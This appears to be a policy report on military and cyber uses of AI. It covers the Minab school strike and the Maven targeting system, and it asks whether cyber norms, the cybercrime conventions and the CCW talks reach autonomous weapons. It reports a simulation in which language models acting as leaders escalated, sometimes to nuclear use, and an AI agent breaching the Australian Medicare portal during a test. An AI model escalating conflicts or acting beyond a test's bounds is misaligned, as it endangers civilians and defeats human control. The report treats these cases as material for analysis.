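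Officials have disagreed from the start about AI's part in the error. In March, some told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion, and the former military officials interviewed for it blamed outdated data that people had fed into Maven. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given. However, Klare relays a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

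The officials who described the fuller investigation in September were more critical of how people had used the software, saying that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The functions Palantir added afterwards are meant to catch such deficiencies.

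These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody has published evidence that an AI system chose the school by itself, and wrong records can kill people without any AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases had never recorded that the embassy had moved. But the investigators can be right that the software made people less careful, even if Palantir is right that it did not malfunction. Nobody would have been checking for old data if the staff assumed that Maven was doing it and Palantir thought it was the military's job.

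It is harder to say how much the speed mattered. Maven helped planners process a very large number of targets in a few days, which left less time for each one. But the analyst's observation had been in the wrong system since 2019, and nobody had acted on it in nearly seven years, so a few more weeks of planning might not have changed that.

The legal findings don't depend on any of this. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, failed to verify it adequately, and was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. This account differs somewhat from the one about an old database entry, though both could be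 true. In March, after the first reports that outdated targeting data was to blame, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as IHL requires.

### Three hard cases

After the enemy changes its camouflage, a drone unit might improve a weapon already in use by retraining its recognition software overnight on pictures from that day's fighting. A human still decides on each attack if an operator has to confirm the target. A drone that attacks whatever its software recognises is fully autonomous, and the only human decision left is whether to launch it. Whoever launches it in the morning may know little about how it now behaves, because it passed its tests with the old software.

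States that review new weapons for legality would have to decide whether the retrained drone counts as new. Whether anyone tests the drone again may matter more, because the new software might be better at finding tanks but also mistake more tractors for them. A short standard test before the morning's flights could reveal this.

A targeting tool whose operator approves almost every suggestion is still a decision-support system, and on paper a human makes every decision. A high approval rate could mean that the tool is very good, but it could also mean that the operator has stopped thinking. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine recommends. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate.

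Reviewers need more than time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. At Minab, several groups reviewed the target and none had a reason to question it, because they were all working from the same mistaken classification. Human review is much more useful when the reviewer has a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph, and can reject a target without having to justify the delay to an impatient superior. An army could measure how well its officers review targets by planting false ones in the list and counting how many they reject, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

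The third case is a civilian engineering model that helps to design a missile part. This is design and testing, and engineers still choose whether to use the part, while an officer still chooses what to fire at. A rule that humans must control attacks would not restrict this use, even if the part let the missile fly much further. The company that made the model might never find out that it was used for a missile, since a request about a part that must survive heat and vibration could also come from someone who builds aircraft engines.

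### Civilian AI in weapons development

The engineering model is one example of a problem that Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) examine for SIPRI in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. They list weapons development, cyberattacks and influence operations among the main ways people can misuse civilian AI. Misuse here means using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would consider harmful.

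Their best evidence concerns drones. Civilian drones for farming or photography increasingly have AI features that let them navigate by themselves and track people and objects. States and armed groups have quickly adopted these features in war. The Chinese company DJI, the market leader, has publicly opposed any combat use of its products, yet armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Boulanin and colleagues compare DJI to Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of ISIS. They acknowledge that people can use many ordinary products for violence, but they think AI is different because it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated attacks, lets people operate at a larger scale and may introduce new ways to cause harm.

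There is much less evidence for new kinds of weapon. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI designed new toxic molecules, but a molecule designed on a computer is far from being a weapon. They also note that AI researchers tend to worry that models will give people the knowledge to make biological weapons, whereas biosecurity specialists point out that an attacker also needs money, practical ability and intent. Such weapons were neither easy nor cheap to produce in past state programmes.

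Experts in a small survey in the SIPRI report were similarly cautious. Ten of the 14 who rated their concern about AI's use in physical attacks gave it four or five out of five. But only three of 11 said generative AI had been game-changing for physical threats, compared with nine of 14 for digital threats. The groups are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the answers suggest that experts can be very worried about physical attacks without thinking that AI has transformed them.

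Open release of models and data could make commercial drones easier to weaponise. Boulanin and colleagues also take seriously the opposite risk, that states without access to advanced AI might feel inferior and turn to other destabilising weapons. They recommend that developers look for harmful uses early and design against them, but they don't think companies can manage this without governments. Small firms told them that military or harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority. DJI's experience suggests that a company that opposes such uses can do little to stop them once others have its product.

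### Does better precision protect civilians?

The case for optimisation is that a more accurate weapon misses less often and can carry a smaller warhead, while better software could help people tell military targets from civilian ones. Human judgement is unreliable. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. A system that sorted the information properly might have saved them.

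Greater accuracy can prevent some kinds of error, but only if the target is the right one. The missiles that hit the school at Minab seem to have gone where planners sent them, so better guidance would not have saved it, though better checking of the intelligence might have. Recognition software could help with that checking, but it isn't yet reliable enough to trust alone. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent.

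The number of strikes matters as well. Suppose AI cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from two per cent to one, but lets an army carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000. The army then hits the wrong target 30 times instead of 20, even though each strike is less likely to do so. Semafor similarly suggests that autonomous weapons could be safer overall and still "make deadly errors at scale". Feldstein adds that when software does much of the work of turning intelligence into targets, a single design flaw can have outsized effects.

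Speed has also not brought the victory that might justify the extra risk. US officers see it as a clear advantage in combat because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. But by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war continued into late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success.

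Mistakes can also start a conflict with a country outside the war. In spring 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship, with military aircraft already in the air, because an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. People who read the report may have had no way to tell that its central claim came from a chatbot. The evidence is four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not commented, but this is the most worrying example of escalation so far because China is a nuclear power.

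The experimental evidence on escalation is weaker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were more common overall. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. The simulations used invented countries, and the models are now obsolete. The results give a reason not to let a language model manage a crisis, but they don't show how officers would behave with one as an adviser.

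There is little evidence on whether AI has reduced civilian deaths overall. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't know whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the results of their operations. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has instead cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant might help the remaining staff get through more cases, but it can't make up for missing records.

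Lewis thinks AI could help prevent strikes like the one on Minab. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and software that only copies existing military tasks will make those errors faster. Software could instead challenge the assumptions, as Palantir's new functions are supposed to. But he says militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

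## Whether international rules on cyber operations reach automated attacks

Governments wrote most of the rules on cyber operations before AI could run an attack, and they avoided tying them to any one technology. A report from earlier United Nations talks recorded "broad agreement" that measures on responsible state behaviour should remain technology-neutral. So using an AI agent to carry out an attack doesn't by itself exempt the attack from the rules. But many of the rules depend on who launched an attack, what they intended and whether another government knew about it, and AI can make all three harder to establish.

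Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. The group that launched it works from a second country, and the intelligence service of a third may be paying the group. Its members told the agent to find poorly defended organisations and extort them, and the agent picked the hospital. A similar attack, without an AI agent, hit Ireland in 2021, when the ransomware gang Conti forced the health service to shut down computers across the country.

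### When a state is responsible

In 2013 a UN expert group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. States may not use force against each other or intervene coercively in each other's affairs, whether with missiles, hackers or AI agents. If the intelligence service had run the hospital attack itself, its government could not escape responsibility by blaming the agent, because a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs even when they exceed their orders.

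Governments still disagree about how serious an operation has to be before it breaks the law. At a UN session in July 2026, Costa Rica argued that an operation can be legally significant if it causes physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, transcript). New Zealand noted that states have not settled when an operation becomes coercive. The hospital attack would probably meet Costa Rica's description because the computers stop working, but it is less clear that a ransom demand to a hospital coerces the government.

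IHL would protect the hospital more clearly, but only in an armed conflict. In 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes governments, adopted a resolution that medical facilities must be respected and protected in armed conflict, including from digital operations. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) recommends that states build on this resolution at the UN. However, the final report of the UN talks that ended in 2025 contained no explicit language on IHL, which Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, called "especially regrettable". Cuba objects that applying IHL automatically would be a step towards militarising cyberspace and would let states claim self-defence against a cyberattack. Switzerland's group says that applying IHL does not make conflict more likely, and that failing to apply it leaves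 civilians less protected.

The group in the example isn't part of any government. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The Commission added that the act must be an integral part of the operation that the state directed. If the intelligence service asked for economic disruption and the AI agent then chose a hospital, lawyers could argue over whether attacking the hospital was part of the operation or a side effect. Human proxies also choose their own targets, but they often discuss the choice, and investigators can sometimes intercept those messages. An AI agent may leave only a log on the attackers' computer.

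AI also changes the technical evidence of who carried out an attack. Investigators often recognise a group by its malware, which is less useful if an agent keeps rewriting the malware or if many groups use the same free framework. AI can make attackers harder to identify when they download a model and run it themselves, but easier when they use a commercial service, because the company that runs the model may have a record of what they asked it to do, as Anthropic did in 2025.

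A government may be confident about which group carried out a cyberattack but lack the evidence to accuse a state. Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, blamed pro-Russian hackers for publishing his personal data but said he was not accusing the Russian government because he had no evidence of its involvement, according to Okaz's *هجمات إلكترونية تستنفر مجموعة السبع.. واتهامات لمتسللين موالين لروسيا*.

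### The eleven norms and attacks nobody intended

The eleven norms of 2015 are voluntary, and the UN later confirmed them, as CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* (2026) recounts. Three of them are restraints. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The other eight encourage states to:

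- cooperate on security
- consider all the relevant information about an incident
- help to prosecute criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer other states' requests for help
- secure supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools
- report vulnerabilities responsibly.

The norm on critical infrastructure is the most relevant to the hospital, and a United Nations report lists attacks on the health sector as a specific concern. Under this norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. However, a state that released a badly tested agent could shut down a hospital without intending to, and the norm doesn't clearly cover recklessness. General international law can be stricter, because a state may be responsible for some breaches regardless of its intent.

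Some criminals may already have caused unintended damage through automated attacks. Michalis Bletsas, head of Greece's cyber security authority, suggested that attackers may have lost control of the automation in recent attacks on European supermarket chains, which could explain why nobody claimed responsibility. Reporter.gr's *Δεν είναι καλό να συνδέουμε τα πάντα στο διαδίκτυο* presents this as an estimate, not a finding.

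The norms are weakest when nobody meant to attack a real system. An OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was a private company's mistake, and such mistakes do not normally count as acts of the company's government. None of the eleven norms covers containing an agent during a test or telling the victim's government when it gets out. The closest one encourages states to report software vulnerabilities, but Australia would not have learned from such a report that an agent had entered its portal.

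### What the host country should do

In the hospital example, the third country's government has an important role because its police can arrest the group even if nobody ever proves who paid it. South Africa said in July that a state that learns of harmful activity coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it. This obligation doesn't require states to monitor every computer in the country.

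Governments disagree about whether this is only a voluntary norm or also a binding duty, known as due diligence. The EU listed due diligence among the existing rules of international law in July. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* also treats it as binding on every state, whether or not it has signed a treaty. But the United Kingdom argued in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace. The host could therefore agree that it should help but deny that international law requires it to.

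The wording causes another difficulty, because an "internationally wrongful act" is normally a breach of international law by a state. If the group turns out to be purely criminal, the host could argue that the norm never applied. Doubts about the group's ties to a state therefore affect the host's duty as well as the suspected sponsor's. The norm on requests for help largely avoids this problem because it calls on states to respond when another state asks them to stop malicious activity against its critical infrastructure, whoever is behind it.

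A host is also responsible only for what it knows about. The agent may finish encrypting the hospital's records within hours, before anyone in the host government has read a message about it. Afterward, the host can still preserve evidence, seize servers and arrest people. Quick notice could help more if the agent was moving from one hospital to another.

CircleID argues that agreement on due diligence has not changed behaviour. Its best evidence is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. Their locations are known, and some local authorities protect them. Authorities in Myanmar and Cambodia have raided some compounds, so CircleID's claim that "Nothing has happened" goes too far. But much of the pressure for those raids came from China, a powerful neighbour whose citizens were among the victims. A small country whose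 hospital has lost its records would have much less leverage.

The UN's directory of contact points could at least shorten the delay. Since 2024, governments have listed in it the diplomats and technical officials whom others can contact in an incident, and more than 100 states had joined by 2025. The hospital's government could use it to ask the host to disconnect a server and the suspected sponsor whether it knows anything. An answer might be false, but it could also prevent retaliation against the wrong country. The directory would also help with accidental intrusions if the company responsible had told its own government.

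Joining the directory doesn't oblige anyone to act on a request, and responses still depend on how quickly officials act. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) lists turning the directory into a functioning crisis-communication tool among the results states could realistically achieve soon, so it evidently isn't one yet. This is one of the few subjects on which rival states have similar aims. Russia also pressed for improvements to the directory in July, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

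### The Global Mechanism

The UN talks that produced these norms took place in temporary groups. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly endorsed a plan for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. The mechanism is open to all UN members and holds a plenary session each year, with a review conference in 2030. EU Cyber Direct points out that diplomats no longer have to spend time negotiating what will replace the current group. They also no longer have a deadline forcing them to agree on a text.

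Every decision in the forum requires consensus. Delegations failed to adopt an agenda at their organisational session in March 2026, and the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, needed months of consultations before they approved one in July, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. Later that day, China objected to choosing discussion topics by how many delegations supported them, which it thought would "turn consensus into a certain kind of voting", according to a second transcript. The forum will struggle to keep up with a technology whose abilities roughly double in the four months that delegations took to agree on an agenda.

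At the plenary of 20 to 24 July, delegations discussed AI mainly as a threat. France, Japan and Brazil were among those that said it helps attackers find vulnerabilities, work faster and manage with less skill, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI. But the UN's new AI bodies cover only non-military uses, so the Mechanism and those bodies could each leave military cyber agents to the other.

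The major powers raised different concerns. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reports that China accused one state, clearly meaning the United States, of building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations. China also objected to Western countries discussing the most advanced AI models among themselves, and wanted all interested states to take part. The US representative said threats came from particular countries and named Iran. Russia proposed four threats for discussion, including the "militarisation of the private sector" and hidden functions in software, but not AI.

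The Mechanism has two thematic groups for more practical work, which are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. López sent states a proposal on the groups' topics on 31 August and guiding questions on 16 November. Australia and Egypt will lead the first group, on emerging threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the second, on the basic capacities states need to protect critical infrastructure and carry out what they have agreed. An AI-run attack on a hospital fits the first topic well. International law has no group of its own, although some states wanted one, as interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* explains. The groups' discussions are informal, so anything they recommend will still need consensus in the plenary.

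Many of the people who know most about such attacks will have limited access. States blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part this year, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). A single state can block an organisation without giving a reason. López consulted the eight states that had objected, but none changed its mind. Hakmeh and Kaspar are not neutral, because their own organisations were among the 50, but the British delegation made a similar complaint about the exclusion of experts from the University of Exeter, where scholars had published a handbook to help governments work out their legal positions on cyberspace.

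According to Kommersant, Russia's explanation is that participating organisations should be objective and that some applicants had made politicised statements. European countries also blocked some Russian organisations. States can still invite outside experts to brief the thematic groups, and the excluded organisations can submit written comments. But companies often see AI-run attacks before governments do, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. If diplomats hear from experts at these companies only by invitation, they may learn about new kinds of attack late.

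### A new treaty or the existing law

Most opponents of a new treaty think that binding law already exists and that the eleven norms add to it. South Korea said on 22 July that existing law provides "a sufficient legal foundation", while Ireland saw gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no clear sign of significant gaps in the law itself. Kommersant is therefore partly misleading when it describes the main dispute as one between Russia and its supporters, who want legally binding rules, and most Western states, which want voluntary ones.

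Russia has proposed a UN convention on international information security, which China called a very good basis for discussion. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also want binding rules. Russia argued that states can choose to observe voluntary norms, but that only treaty obligations can be implemented. Iran argued more persuasively that if existing law were enough, states would not have needed to negotiate a convention on cybercrime. That shows that a new treaty can be useful where existing law is limited, as it was on sharing electronic evidence, but not that states need one to forbid attacks on each other, which the UN Charter already restricts.

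France complained that the strongest supporters of a treaty were the ones violating existing law. This is a good reason to doubt their motives, but a treaty could still be useful to others. Kiribati's objection was more practical. Its three-person delegation also handled the country's cyber security, incident response and legal work. Negotiating the cybercrime convention took three years and nearly all the delegation's capacity, and afterwards, Kiribati said, "our networks at home were not one day better defended". It wants help applying the current law before it considers a new one.

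Brazil sees no contradiction between applying existing law and later adding specific binding rules. This approach suits automated attacks well. The ban on intervention needs no AI-specific version, but a duty to contain agents during tests would be new, and a treaty could also settle whether due diligence is binding. The debate on 22 July barely covered these points. Supporters of a treaty mostly cited older problems, such as anonymity, attribution and the role of private companies.

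In the hospital example, a treaty that made the eleven norms binding would give the victim's government a stronger claim against a host state that refused to help, but it would not reveal who had paid the group.

### The cybercrime conventions

The rules on crime cover the hospital attack most clearly. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to criminalize entering a computer system without permission or interfering with its data or operation. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence, and each keeps a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. The convention had about 80 parties by late 2025, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not Russia or China.

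The UN Convention against Cybercrime works in a similar way and was meant to be global. It is often called the Hanoi Convention, after the city where it opened for signature in October 2025. Russia, which had proposed it, said in July 2026 that 78 countries had signed. Signing does not make a state a party, and the convention takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for the meetings of its future parties, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental organisations. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, wrote in late November that states had yet to test the convention in practice.

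Both conventions can cover the attack without mentioning AI. The people who launched the agent intended it to break into computers and extort the owners, so they committed a crime even if they never chose this hospital. If a company's agent escapes from a test, its staff have probably not committed the crime of illegal access, because these offences generally require intent and the staff meant to attack a simulation. They may still be liable for negligence under national law. Accidental intrusions therefore fall outside both the norms for states and the main rules on cybercrime.

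Some governments want to add AI offences to the Hanoi Convention. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's broader draft includes the criminal use of AI. The EU, Norway, the UK and New Zealand want evidence of a gap first. Anjum and Abdalla agree, arguing that using AI does not automatically make an act a new kind of crime. They are right about the hospital attack, which is already an offence under the convention. China's proposal would not cover that attack because it concerns speech.

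Both conventions work much better against criminals than against states because they rely on governments to investigate people within their reach. A government that ordered an attack has no reason to prosecute its own officers, and it can refuse a request for evidence if it thinks complying would harm its security. According to CircleID, the Hanoi Convention also "reaches its limit" when a host state is unwilling to cooperate or its institutions are complicit. In the example, the host's police might arrest the group within days if it was an ordinary gang, but the host might not answer the request for help if a friendly country's intelligence service was paying the group.

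### The Pall Mall Process and hacking tools

The group also had to get its tools from somewhere. In 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. More than 20 states backed its voluntary code of practice in 2025. The code encourages governments to oversee their own use of such tools and to regulate the companies that sell them. Israel, home to some of the best-known spyware companies, was not among the original supporters. There is some interest in the subject outside the Process, as EU members were among those worried about the spread of these tools at the July plenary.

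The code could matter if the group had bought access to the hospital's systems from a commercial supplier. A government that had signed it would be expected to ask how the supplier chose its customers. But much of the AI-run hacking of autumn 2026 relied on ARTEX, which was free, so there was no seller to license or customer to check. Strict controls on similar software could also hurt defenders, who use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The 2015 norm against the spread of malicious tools covers both free and paid software, but it doesn't specify when a testing tool becomes malicious.

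### Results on the five tests

| Framework | Scope | Legal force | Membership | Checking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General international law | Covers attacks by states, with or without AI | Binding | All states | No body routinely establishes who attacked | Disputed |
| Eleven norms and contact directory | Cover deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure, but not accidents in tests | Voluntary | All UN members; over 100 states in the directory | None | No demonstrated reduction in attacks |
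| Global Mechanism | Can discuss AI-run attacks | Recommendations, by consensus | Open to all UN members | None | Too early to judge |
| Budapest Convention | Covers criminals who use AI, but not state operations as such | Binding | About 80 parties, without Russia or China | Parties review its implementation | Helps police where governments cooperate |
| Hanoi Convention | Similar to Budapest | Binding on parties once in force | 78 signatories by July 2026 | Rules for its meetings still in dispute | Untested |
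| Pall Mall Process | Covers commercial tools, but not free ones | Voluntary | More than 20 states | None | Unclear |

The rules are strongest on scope, at least for attacks that somebody intended. General international law and the norms also have broad membership, including every major cyber power, which is unusual in arms control. The rules are weakest on checking compliance, and some governments want to keep it that way. In July, Russia said it would discuss a checklist for carrying out the norms only if it stayed voluntary and did not become a way for some states to report to others.

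The evidence that these norms restrain states is also poor. If the UK and the EU are right to blame Russia's security service for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure ten years after its own expert helped to write it. Most of that failure has nothing to do with AI. A government willing to attack a power grid with human hackers would probably use an AI agent too, and doing so may give it a better excuse.

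## Whether international rules on weapons reach AI-improved systems

International humanitarian law (IHL) covers weapons more clearly than cyber operations, because governments wrote it with weapons in mind. The duties it places on attackers apply to a drone with new recognition software just as they do to a rifle. If nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires, using it is unlawful even if no treaty mentions it.

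The people who use a weapon also can't shift the blame to it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that government experts used that December, states that international humanitarian law (IHL) imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". But most of IHL concerns the conduct of attacks, and engineers and officials make many of the choices that determine how an AI-improved weapon behaves months earlier, when they pick the training data and decide how much testing is enough.

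### Weapons reviews and software updates

The main rule on those earlier choices is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers do this, no outside body checks their work, and the state doesn't have to publish the result.

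More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Iran and Türkiye are not, but the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Joining the protocol doesn't guarantee that a state carries out reviews. Researchers have usually put the number of states with a known review procedure at around 20, though others may review weapons in secret.

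Article 36 does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a software update calls for another review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long advised states to review a weapon again after a change that alters how it works. This advice is simple to follow when a weapon gets a larger warhead, but much harder when a drone unit retrains its recognition software every night. Requiring legal review of every update would probably lead the unit to stop reporting them, but without any further review, the unit would soon be using a weapon that works differently from the one approved.

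The December draft had a reasonable compromise, under which states should review a modification if it had "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A short test of each update could show whether its impact was significant.

Governments did not agree on this provision, so they have not settled the most important question for AI-improved weapons, which is when and how to review modifications. At a preparatory meeting on 8 September 2026, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects that still needed work, and the United States said the experts had run out of time to settle the question (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

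### The text of September 2026

That meeting followed three years of work by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It adopted its report on the night of 4 September. The elements are not binding, and the day before the report was adopted, the Portuguese delegate reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty. But the elements are the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted.

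The group first had to define the weapons it was discussing. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it provisionally defined them as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. This was close to the Pentagon's definition. By December 2025, the draft covered only systems that could identify, select and engage a target. It included systems used only to injure people or destroy objects, despite the word "lethal" in the term being defined.

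Hours before the group adopted the final version, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a transcribed UN session that the text should be read as classifying systems by what they are capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. A drone with an automatic attack mode could therefore be a LAWS even if its maker had designed it mainly for use with an operator. Classifying systems by capability is a good choice because outsiders can test what a machine does more easily than they can establish what its designers intended.

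The description leaves out weapons sent against specific targets that people have already chosen. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. Choosing only a category of target is not enough to exclude a weapon. Suppose an officer sees four tanks on a ridge and fires a missile that steers itself towards them. The description doesn't cover that missile, but it does cover a drone sent to the same ridge to attack any tanks it finds, because the drone selects which objects to hit. Another United Nations transcript shows that one delegation thought coverage should depend only on who chose the target, and objected to wording that would also have made the moment of engagement matter.

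#### Prohibitions

The most useful prohibition concerns predictability. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a paragraph in the July draft that would prohibit using LAWS when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires. This mostly restates the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Still, it gives lawyers something concrete to ask the engineers, such as how the weapon will behave when the weather changes or the enemy repaints its lorries.

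Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapon systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, with an exception for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the later version of this paragraph the day before the group adopted its report. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), transcript). Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia separately wanted text on transfers and the risk of weapons reaching the wrong people.

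The ICRC had also asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces and criminals would get hold of them. The second would have allowed LAWS to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a drone finds it. The December draft had included a similar limit, but it was gone by July.

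#### Human judgement and control

As in 2023, the argument over the human role was about a few words. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, the American and Turkish delegations both described the text as dealing with "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching it to both nouns.

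The word order matters because, if control need not be human, a government could argue that limits programmed into the weapon in advance are enough. Italy described the control as something exercised "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for that argument. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and does not call for constant direct human control, while France said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems. The delegations seem to have agreed on words that each can interpret at home as it likes. According to the UN transcript of the debate, one delegation pointed out that this could matter later because a court may need to know who had control to decide who is responsible for a war crime.

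The December draft also had practical measures for keeping control:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning as it goes
- a way to deactivate it in time.

These were the most valuable part of the draft because an army can write them into its orders. It is less clear how much of them remained in the adopted text. Türkiye was still discussing the paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, but France said afterwards that this subject needed more work, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying judgement and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine's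 *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-selected targets before a strike. Most people probably assume such a check is already required. The RBC-Ukraine report is second-hand, but it fits Austria's complaint.

#### Testing and legal reviews

In July, the draft also required testing LAWS in realistic and varied conditions and making sure that their targeting functions were adequately predictable and reliable. In den Bosch softened a related paragraph in September. It had required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's effects, and he changed this to ensuring that the effects "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. His reason is fair, but the new wording would allow a commander to launch a weapon whose effects someone else understands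 and the commander does not.

The paragraph on legal reviews uses the word "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and did not accept that the "must" paragraphs reflect customary law binding on all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had argued in March for turning this part of the draft into legal duties. That did not happen, so no state gained a new duty to review its weapons between August and September.

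Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", while India called it "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". Both descriptions are fair. Every state with a serious drone industry could accept the text, largely because it requires little of them that they had not already agreed to.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW had to decide what to do with the elements when they met in Geneva on 16 November. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of over 300 organisations. Africanews reported that around 100 countries backed regulation at the conference.

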